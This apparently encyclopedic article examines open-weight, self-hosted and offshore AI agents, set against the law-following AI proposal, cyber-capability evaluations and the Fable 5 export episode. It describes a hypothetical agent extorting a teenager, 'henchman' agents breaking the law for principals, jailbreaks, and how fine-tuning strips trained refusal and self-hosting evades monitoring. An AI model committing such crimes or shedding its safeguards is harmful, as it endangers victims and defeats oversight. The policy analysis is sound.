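# Open-weight, self-hosted and offshore AI agents beyond institutional controls

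## What it means for an AI agent to run outside institutional control

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, accounts and memory so that it can carry out multi-step tasks, such as reading web pages, writing and running code, sending messages and moving money. Most people use agents through a company's servers, where the company can see their requests. But anyone can download the files for some capable models and use them to run an agent at home, or on a machine in a country whose authorities do not help foreign investigators. States and companies apply institutional controls to AI from outside the model, such as licences, identity checks, monitoring, takedowns and prosecution. Most of these controls require someone in a position to apply them, and there may be no such person when an agent runs on a private machine.

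Two agents can respond differently to the same illegal order. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical gang that tells its agent to watch a cryptocurrency chat group for members who have just made large gains, and to extort them. The agent picks a sixteen-year-old whose $1,000 stake has grown to more than $100,000. It identifies him from an email address he once posted and from data brokers' files, fabricates compromising images of him, and gets $90,000 from him by threatening to send them to his family and classmates.

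If the gang gives this order to an agent on a company's server, the model will probably refuse, because its developer trained it to. If the gang disguises the order well enough to get past that training, the conversation still passes through the company's machines. Filters may flag it, staff can close the account, and police can demand to know who opened it. If the gang instead gives the order to an agent on its own computer, the model may well refuse too, since a downloaded model comes with whatever training its developer gave it. But nobody outside the gang sees the request, there is no account to close, and the gang can alter the model until it stops refusing. O'Keefe and colleagues don't specify whose computer their imaginary agent runs on, though that determines which of these things can happen.

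### Weights, hosting and trained refusal

Training a language model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to a prompt. To write text, a computer turns the prompt into numbers and combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, which gives a probability for each possible next fragment of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Turning the model into an agent takes only an ordinary program that reads the model's output, carries out any commands in it, such as opening a web page or running a script, adds the results to the prompt and runs the model again. Anyone with the weights, this software and enough computing power can run the agent without the developer's help.

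With a hosted model, the provider keeps the weights on a server it controls, and users only send requests and get answers. This lets the provider control access through identity checks, monitoring, filters, bans and, ultimately, withdrawal of the service. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Companies can still offer such a model from their own servers, and many users will prefer that to running it themselves. Users who run the model on a computer they own or rent are self-hosting.

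An agent's principal is the person or organisation whose instructions it follows. Whether the agent carries out a harmful instruction depends partly on trained refusal, the model's learned tendency to decline harmful or illegal requests. Developers instil this tendency late in training by showing the model examples of good answers, or by scoring its answers and adjusting its weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. Some developers include legality in their criteria for good answers. O'Keefe and colleagues cite Anthropic's published "constitution" for its Claude models, which steers them away from answers associated with illegal or fraudulent activity, and OpenAI's Model Spec, which requires OpenAI's models to comply with applicable laws.

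Training of this kind makes a model likely to refuse requests that break the rules, but does not guarantee it. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4.5, an early 2025 model that O'Keefe and colleagues use as an example, correctly refused between 85 and 99 per cent of such requests, depending on the test, and answered between 71 and 85 per cent of acceptable ones. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same numbers, called weights, as everything else the model has learned, so a developer that publishes the weights cannot keep refusal under its own control. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, changes the weights. Developers use it to strengthen refusal, but anyone who has the weights can use it to weaken refusal at little cost.

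### The proposal that agents refuse illegal orders

How much of this matters depends on where one thinks the protection against AI-enabled crime should be placed. O'Keefe, who directs research at the Institute for Law & AI, and three co-authors want part of it in the agent itself. They say developers should build AI agents to be loyal to their principals "but only within the bounds of the law", so that an agent refuses to take illegal actions on its principal's behalf. Current models can already read statutes and cases with some reliability. A law-following AI, as they call such an agent, should find the applicable law, reason about it, consult a human lawyer in hard cases, and act accordingly, instead of following a coded list of forbidden acts.

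O'Keefe and colleagues fear the alternative, which they call an AI henchman: an agent that is loyal and competent, and treats the law only as a source of possible trouble for its principal. It would avoid many crimes, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, but would commit one when doing so would benefit its principal and the risk was low. They argue that such agents would make better accomplices than people do. A human accomplice often acts on impulse and may testify in exchange for a lighter sentence. An agent has no sentence to reduce, its principal may be able to erase its memory, and it can work across borders behind software that hides who is giving the orders.

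O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about governments using AI agents. An aspiring dictator today needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. Agents that never refuse would remove that obstacle. Ordinary legal remedies also weaken when an agent replaces an official. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a prison warden who fabricates a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under the federal civil rights statute. But that statute covers only "persons", so if an AI agent did the same thing in a state with strong immunity from suit, the prisoner could not recover damages from anyone. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that before a government gives agents power, it should verify that they will obey the law even when someone instructs them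 not to.

O'Keefe and colleagues do not ask for perfect obedience to every law. They care most about central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs), and they say they are unsure when law-following requirements are justified outside government and similar high-stakes uses. The extortion gang, the case closest to a self-hosted agent, therefore falls in the part of their proposal they are least confident about. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) derives the same basic rule from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. It says developers should train an agent to be loyal to its principal, except where the action would break the law.

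O'Keefe and colleagues do not discuss open-weight models or users who download the weights and train the refusals away. They do expect a "healthy demand" for henchmen, since from a principal's point of view every law-following constraint gets in the way of something the principal wants. Some of the enforcement tools they list could reach a self-hosted agent. They suggest that the law might place duties on people who develop, possess, deploy or use agents, and they note that "possessing" an agent could mean holding its weights. One of their sample rules would make it a violation, with exceptions, to knowingly possess an agent that does not follow the law. They are wary of this rule, because strict limits on who may hold powerful agents could also create risks. They also float computer chips that run only certified agents, and government agents that refuse to deal with uncertified ones. All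 these tools are institutional controls that work through courts, chipmakers and certifying bodies, and they would have to restrain an agent that no longer refuses on its own.

In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) criticizes the technical side of the same weakness, arguing that the proposal is feasible only if agents comply persistently and verifiably in adversarial contexts. A user who holds the weights and wants an agent that will break the law for them is close to the most adversarial case.

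### The reply from institutions

Most research on AI alignment aims at intent alignment, which means that an AI system tries to do what its principal wants. This is a more modest goal than obedience to law. Researchers put it first because nobody can reliably control a system without it, and because it seems easier than teaching a system morals. Intent alignment does not depend on who the principal is. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk quoted by O'Keefe and colleagues, granted in 2023 that perfect alignment techniques would work as well for a dictator as for anyone else. Someone other than the agent must therefore deal with the principal's crimes. The institutional reply to law-following AI is that states already have police, courts and liability rules for people who use powerful tools to break the law, so the agent need not overrule its principal as well.

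The reply appears mostly in objections to Cullen O'Keefe's proposal and in the legal literature on liability, and much less in the writings of alignment researchers. The proposal began as O'Keefe's 2022 series *Law-Following AI* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. O'Keefe anticipated the reply early on, and titled the fourth post "Don't Rely on Vicarious Liability". (Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's wrongs, as an employer does for an employee's.) The opening post, *Law-Following AI 1*, already included the disputed feature, which is that a law-following AI is motivated to obey the law whether or not its human principal wants it to.

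A commenter under *Law-Following AI 1* objected that if a law is obviously a good idea, an AI that follows human preferences will obey it anyway, so the real question is whether laws are the best way to write down what people want. O'Keefe answered that the proposal covers only a defined set of laws, and that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously followed the law than among agents that ignored it. I think the later article, read as a reply to this comment, gives the better answer, which is that an intent-aligned agent follows the preferences of its own principal, who may be a criminal.

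Anat Lior, a legal scholar, has proposed making an AI system's principal liable for the system's wrongs, as an employer is for an employee's. In August 2025 the Institute for Law & AI brought more than forty scholars to Cambridge to discuss law-following AI. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants thought employer-style liability, or rules adapted from corporate liability, could give private users of agents adequate incentives. Participants also noted that markets and existing law would constrain AI systems and the companies deploying them even without new regulation. A footnote in the institute's edition, citing remarks by the participant Paul Weitzel, adds that requirements that apply before deployment would tend to favour established firms and so could concentrate power.

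Other participants doubted that liability would work, because companies that build and deploy AI carry insurance against third-party claims. Liability will therefore change their behaviour only if insurers can price the risk accurately or push their customers to reduce it. In cybersecurity, which looks like a similar market, insurers seem not to have done either well enough to improve security practice. O'Keefe and colleagues had already listed more basic problems in the 2025 article: illegal conduct by an agent can be hard to detect, its causal role can be hard to prove, and some defendants have too little money to pay a judgment. They want law-following agents to complement existing liability rules, which they would leave in place.

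*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises doubts about punishing agents themselves, because their motivations may differ so much from those of people and companies that the threat has no effect, whereas an agent with a built-in respect for law would comply without any threat. The institutional reply can accept this because it aims its sanctions at the human principal, but then somebody has to find that principal. The workshop discussion mostly concerned companies with insurers, customers and a registered address, and a gang running a downloaded model has none of these.

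Each side relies on a condition that depends on where the model runs and may not hold for a self-hosted or offshore agent. The law-following proposal requires the agent to stay as its developer built it, even if the user wants to change it. The institutional reply requires a company or state that can see what the user is doing, or at least reach the user afterwards.

### Four deployment settings

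An agent's model can run in four kinds of places. They differ in who holds the weights, who sees the requests, and which state can compel those parties to hand over records or stop. "Offshore" here means in a jurisdiction that does not regulate the service or does not help foreign investigators.

| Setting | Who holds the weights | Who sees the requests | Which state can compel that party |
|---|---|---|---|
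| A. The developer's own server | The developer | The developer | The state where the developer operates |
| B. Another company hosting open weights in a cooperative jurisdiction | The host, like anyone else who has downloaded them | The host | The host's state, which also assists foreign investigators |
| C. The user's own hardware | The user | Only the user | The state where the user lives, once it knows who the user is |
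| D. An offshore host | The host | The host | The host's state, which does not regulate the service or does not assist foreign investigators |

Some cases share features of more than one setting. A user may rent a bare machine from a data centre and install the model on it. This is still self-hosting, and it resembles setting C because the data centre does not normally read the requests. But the data centre's own state can compel it to identify the customer or switch off the machine. A self-hosting user may also live in a country that ignores foreign investigators. This is still setting C, because only the user sees the requests, but the only state that could compel the user is unlikely to do so on another state's behalf.

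If a developer never releases a model's weights, the model normally stays in setting A, or with partners the developer has chosen, unless someone steals or leaks them. An open-weight model can run in all four settings at the same time.

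## How capable self-hosted agents are and what it takes to run them

The ability to run open-weight models out of a provider's sight would matter little if the models were weak or if few people could afford the hardware. The most detailed measurements of their capabilities concern hacking.

### The AI Security Institute's comparison

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has tracked their hacking ability since 2023. In July 2026 it published its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. The analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers two open-weight models from Chinese companies, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. To measure each model's capability lag, AISI looked for closed models that performed about as well and counted the months between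 the release dates.

The first test consisted of 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, breaking into a website or attacking weak cryptography. AISI graded the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 someone with one to three years in the field, 19 someone with three to ten years, and eight someone with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. (A token is a fragment of a word, the unit in which models read and write and providers bill.) GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

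The second test was a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the strongest closed models at hacking.

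Together, the two tests give a lag of 4 to 7 months. AISI's earlier internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 gave a lag of 6 to 10 months.

The longer test probably shows a larger gap partly because small differences in reliability compound over many steps. An agent that succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time has about a 19 per cent chance of completing 32 steps in a row, compared with about 3 per cent for an agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time. This example exaggerates the effect, because real agents can retry a failed step. AISI can't tell from its data whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for one particular step or because it loses track of a long plan. It also has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, so it treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence than the four-month one.

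Neither figure applies directly to real attacks. The simulated network had no defenders responding to the attack, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly. Safeguards barely hindered either model.

At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 on Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on V4-Pro. So $1,000 buys 11 runs on either Opus model, 21 on GLM-5.2 and 840 on V4-Pro. The pattern was similar on narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against 28 cents for V4-Pro. Cheap runs let an attacker retry a failed attack or go after many targets at once, though the extra runs help much less if most of them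 stall at the same early step.

These are prices for hosted models, not the cost of self-hosting, and AISI notes that its bill may have differed because it ran the open-weight models through other providers. A provider spreads the cost of its chips over thousands of customers, while a person who runs the model alone pays for the whole machine, even when it is idle.

### The lag by December 2026

AISI had promised to test Kimi K3, a larger model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and did so that same month with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American closed models. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten runs, while the two strongest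 closed models did so in six and seven of ten. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

Kimi K3 was much further behind on a second test, in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. It never gained the ability to run any code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. But the agencies had switched off the closed models' safeguards for this comparison. A criminal with an ordinary account gets less out of those models, so the gap is narrower in practice than in the test.

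Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it has the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2 (parameters are the numbers that make up the weights), and Z.ai attributes all the improvement to further training. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multistage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

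Epoch AI combines many hacking tests into one index. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* named GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, against 171 for the leading closed models, and warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. Epoch's lag of six to seven months isn't directly comparable with AISI's four months for GLM-5.2, because AISI counted up to the open-weight model's release and Epoch counted up to October. Closed models first passed 160 in April and GLM-5.3's weights were due at the end of August, so AISI's method gives a lag of between four and five months.

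Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on each of six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 in computing. The fastest attack took 12 hours, and all were finished within 48. But the researchers had first spent over $100,000 on experiments and a realistic test environment, and a similar sum spent on Google's Chrome produced no working attack.

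*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in general ability. Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score on an index of many tests to when the weights of a model with the same score became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Kimi K3 with further training (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. It still led the open-weight models on 3 December, but the lag had grown to 93 days simply because time had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on its release on 1 December. These figures understate the distance to the best models in existence because, as Raschka points out, laboratories may reach a score privately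 before they release anything.

Forecasts of the lag have been inaccurate. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extrapolated the shrinking lag and predicted it would reach zero on a date when Raschka measured it at 93 days.

Estimates also vary with the kind of test. In a May analysis, Epoch AI put the average general lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work. Epoch's trial of AI on its own office work also suggests that open models are further behind than public tests indicate. According to Mantell and Stewart, the closed models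 did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and the open-weight models struggled even with those.

So four to seven months is a reasonable estimate of the lag in hacking, and the lag is probably longer for agents that have to handle new and messy tasks. However, these estimates are for the largest open-weight models, and few people own a machine that can run them.

### Laptops, workstations and racks

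The main obstacle to self-hosting is memory. To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all of its parameters in memory. The space they need in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. Using fewer bits per parameter shrinks the model but lowers its quality somewhat. Large models now use only a fraction of their parameters for each token (about 104 billion of 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3), which reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the next token may use any of the others.

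| Machine | Example | Parameters | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with 32 GB of memory, or one gaming graphics card | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | about 18 GB at 4 bits |
| Workstation with several hundred GB of ordinary memory | Kimi K2.6, heavily compressed | 1 trillion | about 340 GB at roughly 2 bits |
| Server with eight H100 data-centre chips | GLM-5.3 | 700 billion | about 350 GB at 4 bits |
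| Server with eight of the newest data-centre chips | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB at roughly 4 bits |

Models that fit on a laptop are better than their size suggests. In Epoch AI's general index, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from February 2026 scores 144.9, level with Claude Opus 4.1 from August 2025, though each score has a margin of error about ten points wide. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level by April 2025, so the laptop model reached it at least ten months later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best closed models within a year or less.

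A workstation can hold a much larger model but runs it slowly. A desktop with one gaming card and 256 GB of ordinary memory produces perhaps 5 to 10 tokens a second from a compressed trillion-parameter model. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for its network attack. An agent mostly rereads text, which is faster than writing it, but even if only a tenth of those tokens were new output, writing them would take 12 to 23 days. That speed is tolerable for tasks like drafting fraudulent messages but far too slow for an intrusion that defenders might notice.

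The models that lead the hacking tests need data-centre chips. GMI Cloud rents out the H100, a common Nvidia chip with 80 GB of memory, for $2.00 an hour. Eight cost $16 an hour and can hold GLM-5.3 at 4 bits, with memory left for the text it is working on. Renting them for the 48 hours that Ament and colleagues allowed for each browser version would cost $768, close to what they paid for hosted use, although a single server might not do as much work in that time.

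Kimi K3 is too big for such a server. Hyperstack, another cloud company, calculates that its 2.8 trillion parameters need about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, before any overhead, and the actual download is 1.56 terabytes. AMD has published a recipe for running it on one server with eight MI355X chips, which have 288 GiB each. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained K3, so it should need about the same. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, according to the cloud provider Northflank, but that advice is for businesses that serve many customers at once. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after K3's launch because it had run out of computing capacity.

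Hardly anyone would self-host a model of this size to save money. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro on its own servers (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so a user with modest needs pays far less than a private server would cost. The reasons to self-host are privacy, control over the model and freedom from the provider's rules, and these attract hospitals and banks as well as criminals.

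Who can self-host therefore depends on the model. Anyone with a good laptop can run an agent that no outsider sees and that is about as capable as the best closed models were a year earlier. A company, a government or a well-funded criminal group can buy a server, unless chip restrictions prevent it, and run the leading open-weight models just as privately. Anyone else who wants to run those models has to rent a server from a data centre, which can then identify them.

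### From weights to a working agent

To run a model from its weights, a user needs serving software, which loads the weights into memory, accepts prompts and returns text. Moonshot recommends vLLM, SGLang and TokenSpeed for Kimi K3, according to TechInformed. The first two are free to download. The instructions on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, are a few lines long. *Deploy guide & hardware requirements for Kimi-K3* shows that one command starts the server, which then accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's hosted service. A program written for a hosted model can switch to the private one by changing the address it sends requests to.

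The second piece is the agent program, which developers call a harness. It passes commands and results between the model and its tools, and selects what to keep when a long task involves more text than the model can read at once. GMI Cloud says that the choice of harness can shift a model's score on coding tests by 10 to 26 percentage points, which is more than the difference between many closely ranked models.

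Self-hosters don't have to write a good harness themselves, because open-weight models can run in the ones that closed developers have built. GLM-5.3 ranked second on a test of difficult software projects, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and KrASIA reports that it did so inside Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program for its own models. Kimi K3's licence requires certain hosting businesses to sign an agreement with Moonshot, but TechInformed notes that those conditions don't apply to internal use.

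### The lag as time to prepare

While only closed models have a dangerous ability, their developers can choose who gets it first. Defenders can use those models to find and fix weaknesses before an open-weight model makes the same ability available to everyone without the safeguards. For this reason, AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time.

The clearest case so far of an open-weight model catching up began in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete software attacks on its own. Anthropic restricted it to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar ability had arrived, and named GLM-5.3. They work for Anthropic, which competes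 with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and Epoch's index puts GLM-5.3 slightly below Mythos Preview, at 160 against 165. AISI had warned in July that its estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag might not hold for a jump as large as Mythos Preview's, but an open-weight model covered most of that jump in under five months.

Defenders can't use the whole lag to find flaws, because they also need time to write fixes, test them and get them onto users' machines. A published fix also shows attackers where to look. Ament and colleagues had GLM-5.3 work from fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet shipped to users, which left defenders a day or two in those cases. By the end of October, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described emergency responders under strain from a wave of newly disclosed flaws, but Lambert read the strain as a sign that the system was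 working, with more people and money going into repairs.

An open-weight developer can give defenders a little more time by delaying the release of its weights. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but two weeks is short compared with a lag of several months. A closed developer can give defenders more time by granting them access well before the public, even if the lag stays the same.

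Further training is the fastest way to shorten the lag. GLM-5.3 came two months after GLM-5.2 on the same base, and K3.1 Pro came about three months after K3, so a developer need not train a new model from scratch to catch up. Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, also helps, but perhaps less for hacking than for other skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly at building attacks. A plausible reason is that a model can learn only what the stronger model's answers contain, and closed models with working safeguards rarely provide finished attacks.

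*My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues, however, that closed developers could pull ahead by training continuously on feedback from their users. Developers don't get this feedback from models that people run privately. The essay also argues that the long-run gap between open and closed models depends more on economics than on ability, because someone has to keep paying for larger training runs and then give away the results.

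## Why customer checks, monitoring and withdrawal stop at the download

Access controls (identity checks, monitoring, filters, bans and withdrawal) each depend on something the provider holds, such as the list of accounts, the connection between the user and the model, or the only running copies of the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, other people can run their own copies and control the accounts and connections used to reach them.

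### One request on a developer's server

Suppose a user asks an agent to break into a company's network and copy its customer records. Claude Fable 5 is a good example because Anthropic, which launched it on 9 June 2026, has described the model's safeguards in detail.

The user first needs an account. This check works only if the provider controls every route to the model, and even then it may reveal little about the user. According to the R Street Institute, an American think tank, signing up takes an email address and a registration form that doesn't ask for nationality. A user can hide their location by sending internet traffic through another country with a virtual private network (VPN). Anthropic is much stricter about Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, which it at first offered only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

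The request then passes through classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for misuse. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, they cover hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation. If a classifier flags the request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to also block some harmless requests, and they trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. They work because the user can send text to the model only through the provider's filter.

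If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it because of its training. This safeguard depends on the provider keeping the weights to itself, since a user who had them could train the refusal away. Classifiers can also stop an answer partway through, because the text appears on the provider's machine before it reaches the user. In one outside test of these safeguards, Fable 5 did not comply with any single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, even when testers used 30 publicly known jailbreaks (ways of wording a request to get past safeguards). Longer attempts are harder to stop, and the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a jailbreak that would work across many kinds of request.

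Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days to find attacks spread over many requests. An agent might scan a network in one session and write a password-guessing program in another, and each could look innocent alone. To connect them, the provider needs stored records and a way to tell that the requests came from the same user.

If reviewers conclude that the user is attacking someone, the provider can close the account and report the user to the police. Both steps are less effective if the identity check was weak, because the user can open another account under a new name, and a throwaway email address is little help to the police in identifying them. But a false name doesn't help anyone avoid the classifiers or the logging, which work the same way for every user.

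Finally, the provider can add a filter, retrain the model or switch it off. The change takes effect for everyone at once because nobody else has a copy to run.

### The same request on other machines

The table shows what happens to the request in the other three settings: another company's server in a cooperative jurisdiction (B), the user's own hardware (C), and an offshore host (D).

| Step | What the provider must control | B. Another company's server | C. The user's own hardware | D. An offshore server |
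|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Every route to the model | The host decides what to ask, unless the law does | No sign-up | The host may ask nothing |
| Input and output filters | The path to and from the model | Only if the host installs them | Only if the user installs them | Only if the host installs them |
| Trained refusal | The weights | The host can keep or alter it | The user can keep or alter it | The host can keep or alter it |
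| Logging and review | The server's records | The host decides, unless the law does | Any records stay with the user | The host may keep none |
| Ban | The accounts | Covers one host | Nobody can impose one | Covers one host, if it acts |
| Report to the police | Records that identify the user | The host can report, and police can demand records | Nobody sees anything to report | The host need not answer foreign police |
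| Patch or withdrawal | Every running copy | Covers one host | The user can keep the old copy | Covers one host, if it acts |

Most of the steps can remain in Setting B, but the developer no longer decides which ones. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, counted nine companies offering GLM-5.2 through one marketplace the day after Z.ai published its weights. Each could set its own rules. NVIDIA (2026), for example, applies its own trial terms of service to people who use GLM-5.2 on its servers. Z.ai released the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy and change it and requires little more than a copyright notice. The licence does not require hosts to check identities, keep logs or install filters.

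Anthropic also lets other companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, offer its models, but it sets the terms. The 30-day retention rule applies on those platforms too, and Anthropic can enforce it by withholding the model. Z.ai can't enforce rules this way on a company that already has the weights.

Commercial pressure may also discourage hosts in setting B from adding checks. Almost all of the nine hosts charged the same price for GLM-5.2, so a customer who disliked one host's filters, or was banned by it, could move to another at no extra cost. Governments can counter this by placing the same duty on every host, though some proposals are milder. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

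In setting C, none of the access controls remain. The request goes from the user's keyboard to the user's own processor, so no second party can check it. A company that self-hosts a model can filter and log its employees' requests for its own purposes, and many will want to, but nobody is monitoring the company. The agent may still need other companies' services, and an email provider or a bank can close an account it uses. Those companies see what the agent does on their systems but not its instructions.

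An offshore host in setting D can carry out each step, since it runs the server and holds the accounts. It may ban customers who don't pay or who attract unwelcome attention, but no state is both able and willing to make it do more. This applies only if the host runs the model itself. An offshore website that resells access to Fable 5 can hide its customers' names from Anthropic, but Anthropic still runs its classifiers on their requests, logs them, and can cut off the reseller.

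### The order of 12 June 2026

Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government tested how far it could control a hosted model. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the flaws as minor and already known. The company later reported that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

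On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). This covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. It had often sent such letters to chip exporters about particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

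The government ordered Anthropic to exclude foreigners, which in effect required an identity check the company could not perform. Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. By midnight they were unavailable worldwide.

Two weeks later the Commerce Department partly relaxed the order. A letter of 26 June let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption also covered those institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that every other organisation still needed a licence and that the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. Anthropic could comply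 with this version because it only had to recognise a list of known customers, which is much easier than finding out the nationality of every account holder.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the Amazon researchers' technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users worldwide got Fable 5 back the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. In under three weeks, Anthropic had withdrawn a model, restored partial access for selected customers, patched the safeguards and put the model back into service, without having to change anything on users' computers.

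### Whether remote access is an export

The order worked in practice because Anthropic complied, but its legal basis was doubtful. American export rules cover sending controlled items and technology abroad. If someone in the United States releases technology or source code to a foreigner, the rules also treat that as a "deemed export" to the foreigner's home country. But a person who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers, while the weights stay on the server.

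Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating this exchange as a release is "a considerable stretch". The Commerce Department said in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology does not alone count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The department could reply that access to a model gives away some of the technology, because a rival can use that access to distil the model. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that there is no reason to treat the possibility of distillation differently.

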